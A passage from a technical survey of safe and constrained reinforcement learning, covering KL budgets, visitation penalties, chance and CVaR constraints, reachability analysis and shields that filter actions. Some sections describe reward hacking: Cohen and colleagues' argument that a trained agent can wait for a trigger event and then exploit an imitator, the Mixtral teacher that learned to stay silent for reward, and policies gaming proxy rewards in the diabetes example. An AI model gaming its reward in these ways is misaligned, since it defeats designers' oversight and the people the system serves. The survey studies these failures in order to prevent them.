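With $B = 5$, the probability of an event can rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 80%, or from 1 in a million to 41%. The budget is an expectation, so a policy can use much more than 5 nats on some runs and almost none on others.

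The limit of 0.01 nats can apply to the average over all steps or to each step separately. A limit on the average lets the policy use all of its allowed deviation on a single decision. A limit on each step lets the policy raise the probability of a 1-in-1,000 choice only to about 0.8%, but it doesn't prevent slow drift. Suppose a reference robot moves one square left or right with equal probability, 500 times. It ends up at least 70 squares to the right about once in 1,000 runs. A policy that moves right 57% of the time is 0.01 nats away from the reference at each step, and it ends up at least that far right in more than half of its runs.

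### When the reference is an imitation

Cohen and colleagues argue that a tight budget may also fail because a designer often has only a model that imitates the trusted policy. Training makes the divergence from the trusted policy to the imitation small, but this doesn't bound the divergence from the new policy to the trusted one. If the trusted robot never crosses and the imitation crosses on 1% of deliveries, a new policy that also crosses on 1% has zero divergence from the imitation and infinite divergence from the trusted robot.

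Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and favours short ones. The argument goes as follows:

1. For each explanation of past behaviour, there is another that agrees with it until some new event $E$ occurs and then switches to maximising the reward.
2. The data cannot distinguish the two before $E$ has happened.
3. If $E$ and the reward function are simple to describe, the second explanation needs only a slightly longer program, so the imitator must give it some weight.
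4. The trained agent can wait for $E$ and then follow the second explanation, at a KL cost of roughly the extra program length in bits.

More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward comes from behaviour nobody wants, which they assume based on earlier work.

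Their experiment used the language model Mixtral as both the imitation and the simulated environment. The agent played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive a student's replies were. With a limit of 20 nats on its divergence from the imitation over an episode of 256 tokens (pieces of text), it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After that, staying silent added little, because the model assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably. A second language model, acting as judge, chose the original model over the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 89%.

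A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitation but moved more than 10 nats from the people it imitated. In longer episodes with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. They therefore recommend setting a budget for the total divergence.

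The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern at a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general.

One proposal is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the trusted policy's behaviour that remains plausible. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a KL budget relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted policy. The proposal could not be tested when it was made because nobody had a practical way to compute such an imitator.

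### Comparing visits instead of actions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) addresses the drift by limiting the divergence between visitation densities. It studies reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the proxy reward used in training but worse than the reference policy on the true reward the designer has in mind. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

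Their measure is the chi-squared divergence, the average of $d^\pi/d^{\text{ref}} - 1$ over the pairs that the new policy visits. It penalises unusual behaviour more heavily than KL does. For a robot that always makes a choice the reference makes 1% of the time, the KL divergence of that choice is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$ under the reference policy, and $\Delta$ stands for the gain in average reward over the reference in standard deviations, then

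$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With $r = 0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true reward is guaranteed to improve once the proxy gain exceeds 1.2 standard deviations. The bound holds only if the new policy goes nowhere that the reference policy doesn't. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give such a guarantee.

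To estimate the ratio of densities, they train a classifier to tell the two policies' visits apart, and they subtract a penalty based on its output from the reward. This is another learned change to the reward, but with a fixed weight and so without a set limit. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
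|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The advantage is large for glucose and tomato watering but small for traffic. A variant that compared only states reached −2.18 on traffic, hardly better than the reference. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing visits is the same as comparing actions.

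Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that these results come from the penalty weights that gave the best true reward, which a designer cannot observe. They also found that the classifier had too little training, which made its estimates so poor that policies still visited state-action pairs the reference policy never visits, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Training the classifier for longer greatly reduced these visits.

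Liu and colleagues' own method maximises the return under the worst reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. The resulting penalty is stronger by a factor of $1/r$, or more than three for $r = 0.3$, although a correction term partly offsets this. The method had the best worst-case return, as expected, because it optimises that quantity. A better test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. On the traffic and pandemic tasks, the method had a higher average return and a lower variance than the original method at most correlations. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, the classifier flagged no unfamiliar pairs for any policy, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

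### A separate multiplier for each state

KL limits also cause problems when the reference policy has very low variance. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, a difference of 0.1 between their means gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats if $\sigma = 0.1$ and 50 nats if $\sigma = 0.01$. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept a reference policy's mean actions fixed and reduced only its variance. This made the gradients explode and training unstable.

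*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) surveys an alternative that measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the reference robot always drives at 1.00 m/s and the new policy always drives at 1.01 m/s, the KL divergence is infinite but the transport distance is only 0.01. Limiting the transport distance guards less well against rare, large deviations, because a policy that drives at 2 m/s on 1% of steps and at 1.00 m/s on the rest has the same transport distance.

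Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, compare mean actions instead. They trained robot arms while a person watched and took over when needed. People act consistently in some situations, such as picking up a decorative knot, and inconsistently in others, such as threading it onto a small hook. A network estimates the mean and standard deviation of the human actions in each state, and the robot's action must stay within a distance of the human mean that grows with the standard deviation. A second network outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. The multiplier rises where the robot exceeds the allowed distance, which gives imitation more weight. Elsewhere it falls, so the robot is freer to follow its critic. This second network learns at a hundredth of the speed of the others because large multipliers had previously made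 training unstable.

The team compared the method with two other reinforcement learners and a pure imitation learner on eight real tasks. It reached 90% success in at most half the time taken by HIL-SERL, the leading earlier method. On the knot task, it succeeded every time after an hour, while the imitation learner dropped to 40% as it trained on more clumsy interventions. When experimenters moved the object during 15 trials on each of four tasks, the method's success rate ranged from 47% to 93% and was the highest of the four methods on every task. In a test on one task, replacing the learned multiplier with a constant weight of 0.5 left early progress equally fast, but performance later declined.

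These results concern learning speed and success. The study measured success, share of human control and episode length, but not how often the robot kept within its bounds. The bounds were also loose, since the update rule allows a squared distance of up to 0.1 even where people's actions never vary. That is a distance of 0.32, when each component of an action runs from −1 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues relax the limit where people are unsure, whereas the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues would take probability away from actions there and ask for help. Relaxing the limit makes sense if the critic can learn a better action by trial and error and mistakes do little harm. The robot arms also had an operator ready to take over throughout training.

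## Limits that hold at every step, with high probability or in the worst episodes

If the corridor robot crosses on 20% of trips, it falls on 0.2% of all trips, and the probability of at least one fall in 100 trips is $1 - 0.998^{100}$, or about 18%. A limit on the average permits this, no matter how serious a single fall is. It also lets good behaviour at one moment offset bad behaviour at another. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car, which must keep its distance from other traffic at every moment because a collision can happen in a single time step.

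The problem doesn't depend on chance events in the environment. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trained policies to balance a simulated double pendulum, using two methods that limit average cost. The resulting policies prioritised the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and met the limit only on average across all starting positions.

### Three stricter limits

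A state-wise constraint must hold at every step. If $h(s)$ is a function that is positive in unsafe states, the constraint is $h(s_t) \le 0$ for every $t$. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost $C$ of an episode exceeds a budget $b$, so that $\Pr(C > b) \le \delta$. With a budget of zero, it limits the probability that anything unwanted ever happens. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction $\beta$ of episodes:

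$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C-\nu)\big]\Big\}$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost that separates the worst fraction from the rest. Three policies with the same mean cost show how the measures differ:

| Cost per episode | Mean | Probability of more than 25 | CVaR of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| 0 in 95% of episodes, 100 in 5% | 5 | 5% | 100 |
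| 0 in 99.5% of episodes, 1,000 in 0.5% | 5 | 0.5% | 100 |

The second policy violates a chance constraint with $\delta = 1\%$ and the third satisfies it, because the constraint counts bad episodes regardless of severity. CVaR accounts for severity, but the designer has to match the fraction of episodes to the rarity of the event. Over the worst 10% of episodes, the second policy's CVaR is only 50. If any cost means an unsafe step, all three policies violate a state-wise constraint.

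Stricter limits usually lower the reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, and policies are also harder to optimise under chance constraints. The robot that crosses on every fifth trip and the robot that crosses at random, with a probability of 20% on each trip, have the same visitation density. The first never makes more than 20 crossings in 100 trips, while the second often does. The density therefore doesn't determine whether a policy meets a chance constraint, and the linear program behind the multiplier method no longer applies.

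### Turning a probability into an expected total

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty with a value constraint that implies the chance constraint. An episode has $T+1$ steps, and the designer wants the probability of ever being unsafe to be at most $\delta$. Each unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe step costs $-\delta/(T+1)$. If $N$ steps are unsafe, the total is

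$$N\Big(1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}\Big) - (T+1-N)\,\frac{\delta}{T+1} = N - \delta$$

An expected total of zero or less thus means that $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$. Every episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$$

For a shift of 1,000 steps and a $\delta$ of 5%, a shift without a fall totals −0.05 and a shift with one step on the floor totals 0.95. If 5% of shifts have one such step and the rest have none, the expected total is zero.

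The converse fails because $N$ can be larger than 1. Suppose the robot stays on the floor for ten steps after each fall. A policy that falls in 5% of shifts meets the chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps per shift is 0.5, ten times the limit of 0.05. To satisfy the value constraint, it would have to fall in at most 0.5% of shifts. The conversion is tight when violations are rare and last one step, and becomes more conservative the longer they last.

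An exact version would give the whole episode a score of $1-\delta$ if anything went wrong and $-\delta$ if nothing did. Mestres and colleagues report that this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. They instead smoothed the step-by-step cost, so that a safe state near the boundary has a higher cost than one well inside. The smoothed cost is never below the original, so the bound still holds.

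Discounting weakens the guarantee, as it does for density bounds. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a non-positive total only implies

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is 1 without discounting and grows quickly with the length of the episode. In the humanoid experiments, an episode had 500 steps, $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\delta$ was 10%. That makes $\kappa$ about 30 and the bound 300%, which rules out nothing. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and a $\delta$ of 5%, $\kappa$ is about 2,300. A designer can restore the original bound by dividing $\delta$ by $\kappa$, but the humanoid's training limit would then be 0.33%. Mestres and colleagues kept the discount because it worked better in practice. Their code also averages costs over segments of 24 or 32 steps that can begin anywhere in an episode. This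 gives late steps more weight than they have in the formula, but the theorem doesn't cover that average.

### The humanoid and the drone

Before each policy update, the training method computes a step with PPO and uses estimates of the constraint's value and gradient to predict whether that step would keep the policy safe enough. If not, the method takes the nearest step that passes this check. With exact estimates and small enough steps, a policy that starts out safe stays safe throughout training. But when the estimates come from samples, the policy may violate the constraint, though with high probability the violation stays below a level set by the estimators' bias and the number of episodes.

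Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl. The walking robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 m high, limit how far it leaned, and keep its centre of pressure within the area its feet supported. It broke these limits far less often than a robot trained with plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. On the squatting task, their method was safer than CPO and performed better, and it was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier at a very similar level of performance. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty's weight was right, but the right weight depended heavily on the task.

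The second robot, a small Crazyflie drone, had to fly to changing targets among moving obstacles. Coming within 0.1 m of an obstacle or the edge of the arena counted as unsafe. In simulation, the method's return was similar to that of PPO with hand-set safety penalties, and its violation rate stayed low throughout training. PPO achieved a higher return by being less safe, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

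Both robots then ran their policies on hardware without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena. These runs show that the policies transfer, but they don't confirm a 5% or 10% limit, because the violation rates come from simulation. The theory doesn't confirm the limits either, since Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments used fewer episodes per update and larger steps than it requires.

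### A budget as part of the state

A policy that sees only the robot's position cannot become more careful after a fall. Sootla and colleagues give it the missing information by adding the remaining cost budget $z_t$ to the state:

$$z_0 = b, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Once the budget is negative, a large penalty replaces the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the problem without a Lagrange multiplier. If the penalty is infinite and the best policy's expected return is still finite, that policy stays within the budget with probability one.

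Suppose the operator allows one fall per day of 100 deliveries. The best policy is to cross until the first fall and then take the long route for the rest of the day. Under this policy, the robot makes 63 crossings a day on average, for a return of about −7.5 per delivery, and never falls twice. A robot that always crosses falls at least twice on 26% of days. With a budget of zero falls, however, the robot can never cross, even if only one crossing in a million ended in a fall, because the limit must hold with certainty.

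Sootla and colleagues tested the method with PPO, TRPO and SAC on a pendulum task, with 100 evaluation episodes for each of five training runs. The method stayed within the budget in every episode, while CPO and the multiplier methods exceeded it in some. On a harder navigation task, a few episodes exceeded the limit, and overly cautious behaviour in a few others lowered the average return. The penalty has to be finite in practice. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced violations on the double pendulum, but at 10,000 and above, numerical problems caused some violations again.

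When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum policy had no information about how much budget remained. It used much less of its budget and did worse at the task. A policy with the budget in its state can also work with different budgets after training, if training draws the starting budget at random. The method doesn't prevent violations during training, and each further constraint would add another variable to the state.

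Dividing by $\gamma$ in the update can cause problems in long episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at the start grows to about 20 by step 300. Sootla and colleagues did not discount the budget in their experiments.

### Chance constraints with a budget

The remaining budget also makes it possible to calculate the probability of a violation step by step. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, keep a table of $q(s,z,t)$, the probability of exceeding the budget from state $s$ with budget $z$ left at time $t$:

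$$q(s,z,t) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; q(s',z',t+1)$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action and $z'$ is the budget left after it. For example, if one fall is allowed and two crossings remain, the robot exceeds its budget only if it slips both times, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01.

Lu and Yi estimate the transition probabilities from samples and, for each entry, use the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with the data. If the resulting violation probability is below $\delta$, the policy meets the chance constraint with high confidence. The learner can reuse the same samples for every policy.

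The method rounds each cost up and the starting budget down to keep the table finite. It can therefore reject a safe policy whose total cost often ends just below the limit, even if the transition probabilities are known exactly. The guarantee also requires finitely many states and actions, known costs, a simulator that can start from any state, and a solver for the constrained planning problem, which may be slow. The number of samples needed to certify safety grows with the inverse square of the margin below $\delta$, and Lu and Yi prove that no method can avoid this growth.

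*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and a penalty with weight $\lambda$ to the reward for going over the budget. A constant penalty per step corresponds to a chance constraint, and a penalty proportional to the excess corresponds to a limit on the expected excess, which is related to CVaR. An infinite weight forbids violations.

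The designer chooses the weight, though, and only finds out afterwards which probability it corresponds to. Jiang and colleagues give a weight that is always high enough for a chosen $\delta$, namely the reward lost by never exceeding the budget, divided by $\delta b$. If the robot may fall more than once on 5% of days, this weight is about 2,930 per fall. A weight of 400 is enough to stop the robot from crossing after its first fall, so under the formula's weight it never falls more than once, even though it is allowed to on 5% of days.

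### Learning the whole distribution of costs

An ordinary cost critic predicts only the mean, so its prediction is the same for all three policies in the table above. A distributional critic predicts many quantiles of the total cost. To learn the 95% quantile, it raises its estimate by a step of 0.95 when an observed total is above the estimate and lowers it by 0.05 when the total is below. These changes balance when 5% of totals are above the estimate. The average of the top quantiles then gives the CVaR of an action.

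Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, use such a critic and include a running total of the cost in the state. They limit the expected excess over the budget, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C-b)]$, to a small tolerance above zero. The excess can't be negative, so with a limit of exactly zero, the multiplier could rise but never fall. They also found that an undiscounted running total worked better than a discounted one.

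Their tests on the CarGoal task, with a budget of 25, compared this limit with a limit on the mean. Some policies trained for a single budget and others for a range of budgets:

| Limit on | Trained for | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | Many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Mean | Many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
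| Excess | One budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Mean | One budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |

All four policies would pass the usual benchmark test, a mean cost of at most 25, although two exceed the budget in about a third of episodes. Among the policies trained for many budgets, the limit on excess removed three quarters of these violations and lowered the return by 2%. Among those trained for one budget, it removed nearly all of them but lowered the return by 18%, and the policy used little more than a tenth of its budget on average.

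On the benchmark, the method matched or beat its competitors on six locomotion tasks and clearly beat them on sixteen navigation tasks. However, its budget could be chosen after training in this comparison, and some of its advantage came from the distributional critic. Moghimi and Ávila Pires offer no guarantee that the learned policy is optimal or stays within its limit.

Any estimate of the worst cases is based on little data. Of 1,000 episodes, only ten inform the CVaR of the worst 1%. Sootla and colleagues tried a limit on the CVaR of the worst 1% as a substitute for one that must always hold. It failed on a robot-arm task. It came fairly close on navigation, but a significant number of episodes still exceeded the limit.

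### Risk per step instead of per episode

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies a broad family of risk measures, including CVaR, to the cost of single steps, weighted by the visitation density. For a fixed threshold $\nu$, a limit on CVaR becomes a value constraint with the cost $\nu + \max(0, c-\nu)/\beta$, which any standard learner can handle. An outer loop adjusts $\nu$ and the multiplier. Other measures in the family replace the second term with a different function.

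This version is easier to optimise, but it doesn't protect against bad episodes in particular. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps and an unsafe step has a cost of 1. A policy with 100 unsafe steps in 5% of episodes and a policy with 5 unsafe steps in every episode are both unsafe on 0.5% of steps, so the mean cost of the worst 5% of steps is 0.1 for both. When the cost can only be 0 or 1, a CVaR limit on steps amounts to a stricter limit on the average. The measure adds more when the cost varies by degree, as speed does.

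The experiments added random noise to the agent's actions. On four navigation tasks, the trained agents had no violations in their last ten episodes, but on three of them they earned much less than unconstrained PPO:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
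| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Ten episodes is a small sample for a claim about rare events. Even if 26% of episodes contained a violation, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing ten in a row without one. On locomotion tasks with a speed limit, the threshold $\nu$ settled at the speed that separates the fastest fraction of steps from the rest, as the theory predicts.

The outer loop makes training slow because each change of $\nu$ or the multiplier requires a nearly optimal policy, and some agents trained for 18 million steps. The method is exact if some policy meets the limits with some margin for every $\nu$ in a region around the best one. It is not known whether the method is exact without this condition.

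### States from which safety can still be kept

Satisfying a state-wise constraint requires foresight, because a state can be safe now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the robot is moving towards a wall at 3 squares per step and can slow down by 1 per step. If it brakes at once, it covers 2 more squares, then 1, then stops, so it needs at least 3 free squares ahead to avoid the wall. If it has only 2, it will hit the wall even though its current state is safe.

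Reachability methods look for the feasible set, which contains the states from which some policy can keep the constraint forever. Yu and colleagues define the safety value of a state as the worst violation that follows under the best policy. It satisfies

$$V_h(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_a V_h(s')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The constraint is still achievable exactly where $V_h(s) \le 0$. If $h$ is minus the number of free squares, the robot's state has a value of 0 with 3 free squares and 1 with 2. With 6 free squares the value is −3, and the robot doesn't have to brake yet.

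A policy that always picks the action with the lowest safety value would stay as far from danger as possible but neglect its task. Yu and colleagues instead maximise the return inside the feasible set and minimise the worst violation outside it, with a separate multiplier for each state. They cap the multipliers, which would otherwise grow without bound outside the set.

Older methods use energy-like functions, such as the barrier functions used in some filters. A designer must choose the form of these functions in advance, and the resulting feasible sets are often smaller than necessary. Reachability can in principle find the largest feasible set, which gives the policy more freedom. It can also handle a budget if $h$ is the negative of the remaining budget.

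The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics and training that starts from every part of the feasible set. If accidents are possible, a worst-case limit becomes too strict, because a 1% chance of a fall rules out the corridor just as a certain fall would. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a function with values between 0 and 1 to extend the analysis to random environments. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the states from which an agent can reach its goal and avoid unsafe states with probability at least $p$. In simulation, its method met this requirement more consistently than earlier methods and at a lower cost.

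With $p$ at 95%, the robot may cross, since 99% of crossings end without a fall. If the requirement applies to each delivery separately, the robot may cross on every delivery, and it would then fall at least once on 63% of days. So the designer has to set $p$ for the whole period that matters.

For most tasks, a neural network has to learn the safety value, and the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies finding the largest feasible set as the main challenge. Early in training, the learned values reflect which states the current policy can keep safe, which may be far fewer than the best policy could. Learning the policy and the value functions together can also be unstable, according to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026). Errors matter most near the boundary of the feasible set.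 If the network assigns −0.5 to a state with 2 free squares ahead, where the true value is 1, the robot will treat the state as safe and hit the wall.

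## Limits on the order of events, and filters that block actions

Suppose the corridor has a spill alarm that sounds for one step, and an all-clear signal that sounds when a cleaner has dried the floor. The operator adds a rule that after an alarm, the robot must not enter the corridor until the all-clear. A bound on states can't express this rule, because the robot's state at the depot is the same whether or not an alarm sounded ten steps ago.

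### From a rule to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about the order of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for time. $X\,p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step, $G\,p$ that it holds at every step from now on, and $F\,p$ that it holds at some point. $p\;U\;q$ means that $p$ holds until $q$ does, and that $q$ does happen in the end. The weak version, $p\;W\;q$, drops the second part. The operator's rule is

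$$G\big(\text{alarm} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{enter}\;\;W\;\;\text{clear})\big)$$

With $U$ in place of $W$, the robot would break the rule if the cleaner never came.

This is a safety specification, meaning any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Every parcel arrives eventually" is not one, because a late parcel could still arrive. The filters in this section enforce only safety specifications.

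A program can translate such a rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads the events of each step and moves between a fixed set of states. The spill rule needs three:

| Current state | Events on this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | No alarm | Open |
| Open | Alarm, robot stays out | Closed |
| Open | Alarm, robot enters | Failed |
| Closed | All-clear | Open |
| Closed | No all-clear, robot stays out | Closed |
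| Closed | No all-clear, robot enters | Failed |

The designer then adds the automaton's state to the learner's state. "At the depot" splits into "at the depot, corridor open" and "at the depot, corridor closed", and the rule about history becomes a rule that the learner must never reach a "failed" state. All the earlier methods can now handle the rule, for instance by assigning a cost of 1 to reaching that state. Without the extra information, the only policy sure to obey the rule would be one that never enters the corridor. Adding it multiplies the number of states by up to the size of the automaton.

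### Building a filter from the rule

A cost still lets the robot break the rule while it learns. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, instead turn the automaton into a filter, which they call a shield. They need a second automaton that describes the environment. It can be coarse, and it contains no probabilities, but it must allow every sequence of events that could really occur. The construction has four steps:

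1. Combine the two automata, so that each state records both the status of the rule and the condition of the environment.
2. Start with the set of all combined states in which the rule has not failed.
3. Remove any state in which some possible observation would leave the robot without an action that keeps it in the set.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more states drop out. The filter then allows exactly those actions that lead to a remaining state.

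Suppose the robot needs a full step to brake. If the alarm sounds when the robot is one square from the entrance at full speed, no action can stop it from entering. Step 3 removes this state, so the filter makes the robot slow down before the entrance on every delivery, even though most deliveries have no alarm.

Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this kind of planning on a tank that must hold between 0 and 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The filter blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit not stated in the rules. The combined automaton had 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

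As long as the environment fits its description, the filter prevents violations of the rule during and after training, whatever the learner does. It blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the description. In a simulated driving task, a learner with the filter never crashed and learned faster than one without it, which was still crashing at the end of training.

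### Accepting a small risk

If 1% of corridor crossings end in a fall, a filter of this kind that must prevent falls bans the corridor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the ban. Its method uses a probabilistic model to compute the risk of each action, which is the chance of a violation if the agent takes that action and is as careful as possible afterwards. An action passes if $\delta$ times its risk is at most the risk of the safest action. Suppose the robot also falls on 0.2% of trips by the long route. It may then cross the corridor with $\delta = 0.2$, because 0.2 × 1% is 0.2%, but not with $\delta = 0.5$, because 0.5 × 1% is 0.5%. If the long route had no risk, no positive $\delta$ would let the robot cross.

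On the arcade game PAC-MAN and a warehouse task, this filter reduced violations and cut the number of training episodes by orders of magnitude. But $\delta$ does not limit the total risk. With $\delta = 0.2$, the robot may cross on every delivery, however much the risk adds up over a day. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters of this type guarantee no level of safety, because they rely on careful behaviour after each decision but never check that it follows.

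Heck and colleagues also prove that no filter can both guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose each delivery starts at depot A or depot B with equal probability. Each depot has a wet corridor with a 1% risk of a fall and a risk-free dry route, and the operator accepts a fall on 0.5% of deliveries. A policy that crosses the wet corridor from only one depot is safe, because it leads to falls on 0.5% of deliveries, but a policy that crosses from both leads to falls on 1%. When a robot at A proposes to cross, the filter cannot observe what the policy would have done at B. A filter that blocks crossings from either depot therefore interferes with a safe policy, while one that permits crossings from both allows an unsafe policy to exceed the limit.

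A filter therefore has to rely on an assumption about what happens on the paths it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues found that a filter based on the worst case allowed the same actions as one that permits no extra risk. A filter based on the best case blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions but gave a weaker guarantee. Their third option uses a single safe set of policies, for example one that allows crossings from A and never from B, and extends it until nothing more can be added safely. This kept the guarantee and was much more permissive, but building it can require a large log of past decisions.

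*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the commitment part of the learning problem. It adds the permitted risk to the state, and the policy chooses how to divide that risk among the possible next states. For example, the robot could assign a risk of 1% to depot A and none to depot B before it knows where it will start. Every policy in the enlarged problem meets the risk limit if the model's probabilities are correct. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns the model during training. This forces a trade-off, because improving the filter may require data from actions it currently blocks.

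### Masking, replacement and projection

A filter that can tell which actions are safe still needs a way to intervene. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways. All of them rely on a check $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 only for actions verified as safe. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never pass an unsafe one.

Masking happens before the policy chooses. The filter verifies every available action, and the policy's probabilities are rescaled over those that pass:

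$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b \varphi(s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

If the robot would enter the corridor with probability 20%, take the long route with 50% and wait with 30%, a mask that blocks the corridor raises the last two probabilities to 62.5% and 37.5%. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes such masks available in standard software. On a grid with lava, PPO without a mask reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while PPO with a mask had only a few violations.

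With replacement, the filter checks an action after the policy proposes it. If the action fails the check, the filter executes a random verified action or hands over to a fallback controller. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the filter takes the first safe one.

Projection executes the verified safe action closest to the one the policy proposes. Suppose a robot can steer between −30° and 30°, only angles between −12° and 12° are safe, and the policy proposes 20°. Projection gives 12°, and a fallback might give 0°. Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking for continuous actions scales the full steering range down to the safe range, which turns 20° into 8°.

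Many projection methods find the nearest safe action by planning several steps ahead. They search for a first action close to the proposed one, followed by actions that lead to a state where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the search fails, the filter continues with its previous plan. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned model with error bounds and requires that, after each action, a backup policy could keep the system safe with high probability. The guarantee depends on the true dynamics lying within those bounds.

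### Barrier functions

A control barrier function makes projection cheap enough to run at every step. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

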